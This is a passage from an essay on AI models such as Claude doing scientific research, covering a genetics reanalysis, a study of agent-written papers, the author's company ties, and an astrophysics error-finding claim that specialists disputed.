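In a similar case from genetics, Claude exactly calculated a 1992 formula about how natural selection affects rare mutations, and applied it to data from about 730,000 people. The Harvard biologist Michael Desai thought the original question had limited value and proposed looking at pairs of neighbouring mutations instead. With new tools, Claude analysed 5.7 billion pairs from 113 Gambian genomes. Gene conversion, in which one stretch of DNA overwrites a similar one, could explain about 95% of the departure from the standard model. According to DeepTech, most classical statistical methods that use such pairs had ignored this process.

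In both projects, the specialist's most valuable contribution was a better question. That may have taken only a conversation, so recording hours would miss much of its importance. Credit is also hard to divide, because the specialists' questions made Claude's calculations worth doing.

A larger comparison gives some support to this pattern. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, summarises a November study in which AI agents wrote 936 research papers. Raters who did not know which papers were which scored the agents' papers higher than recent human papers for rigour, but lower for novelty and significance.

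Schwartz has ties to Anthropic, the company whose model he used. Anthropic published both of his posts, and *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) discloses that he worked as a contractor for the company on that project. Readers might therefore reasonably discount his enthusiasm, but his lists of Claude's errors and his account of the specialists' lukewarm reactions are easier to trust because they don't serve the company's interests.

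### When other people do the checking

Schwartz arranged for experts to check his results before he published them. An AI user can instead publish first and leave others to check the results afterward. In November, a widely shared post said that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The number came from a detailed examination of 659 papers.

*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that many of these "errors" were the AI's own. Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few. The first concerned a 2015 paper that said its galaxy simulations agreed with observations. Torrey thought this claim was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, and therefore not an error. He also found that Claude's correction relied too heavily on one calibration method that astronomers generally avoid.

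Durrett does not estimate how many of the 872 are wrong. If a specialist needed half an hour for each, checking them all would take about eleven working weeks, and the cost of running Claude would not include that time.
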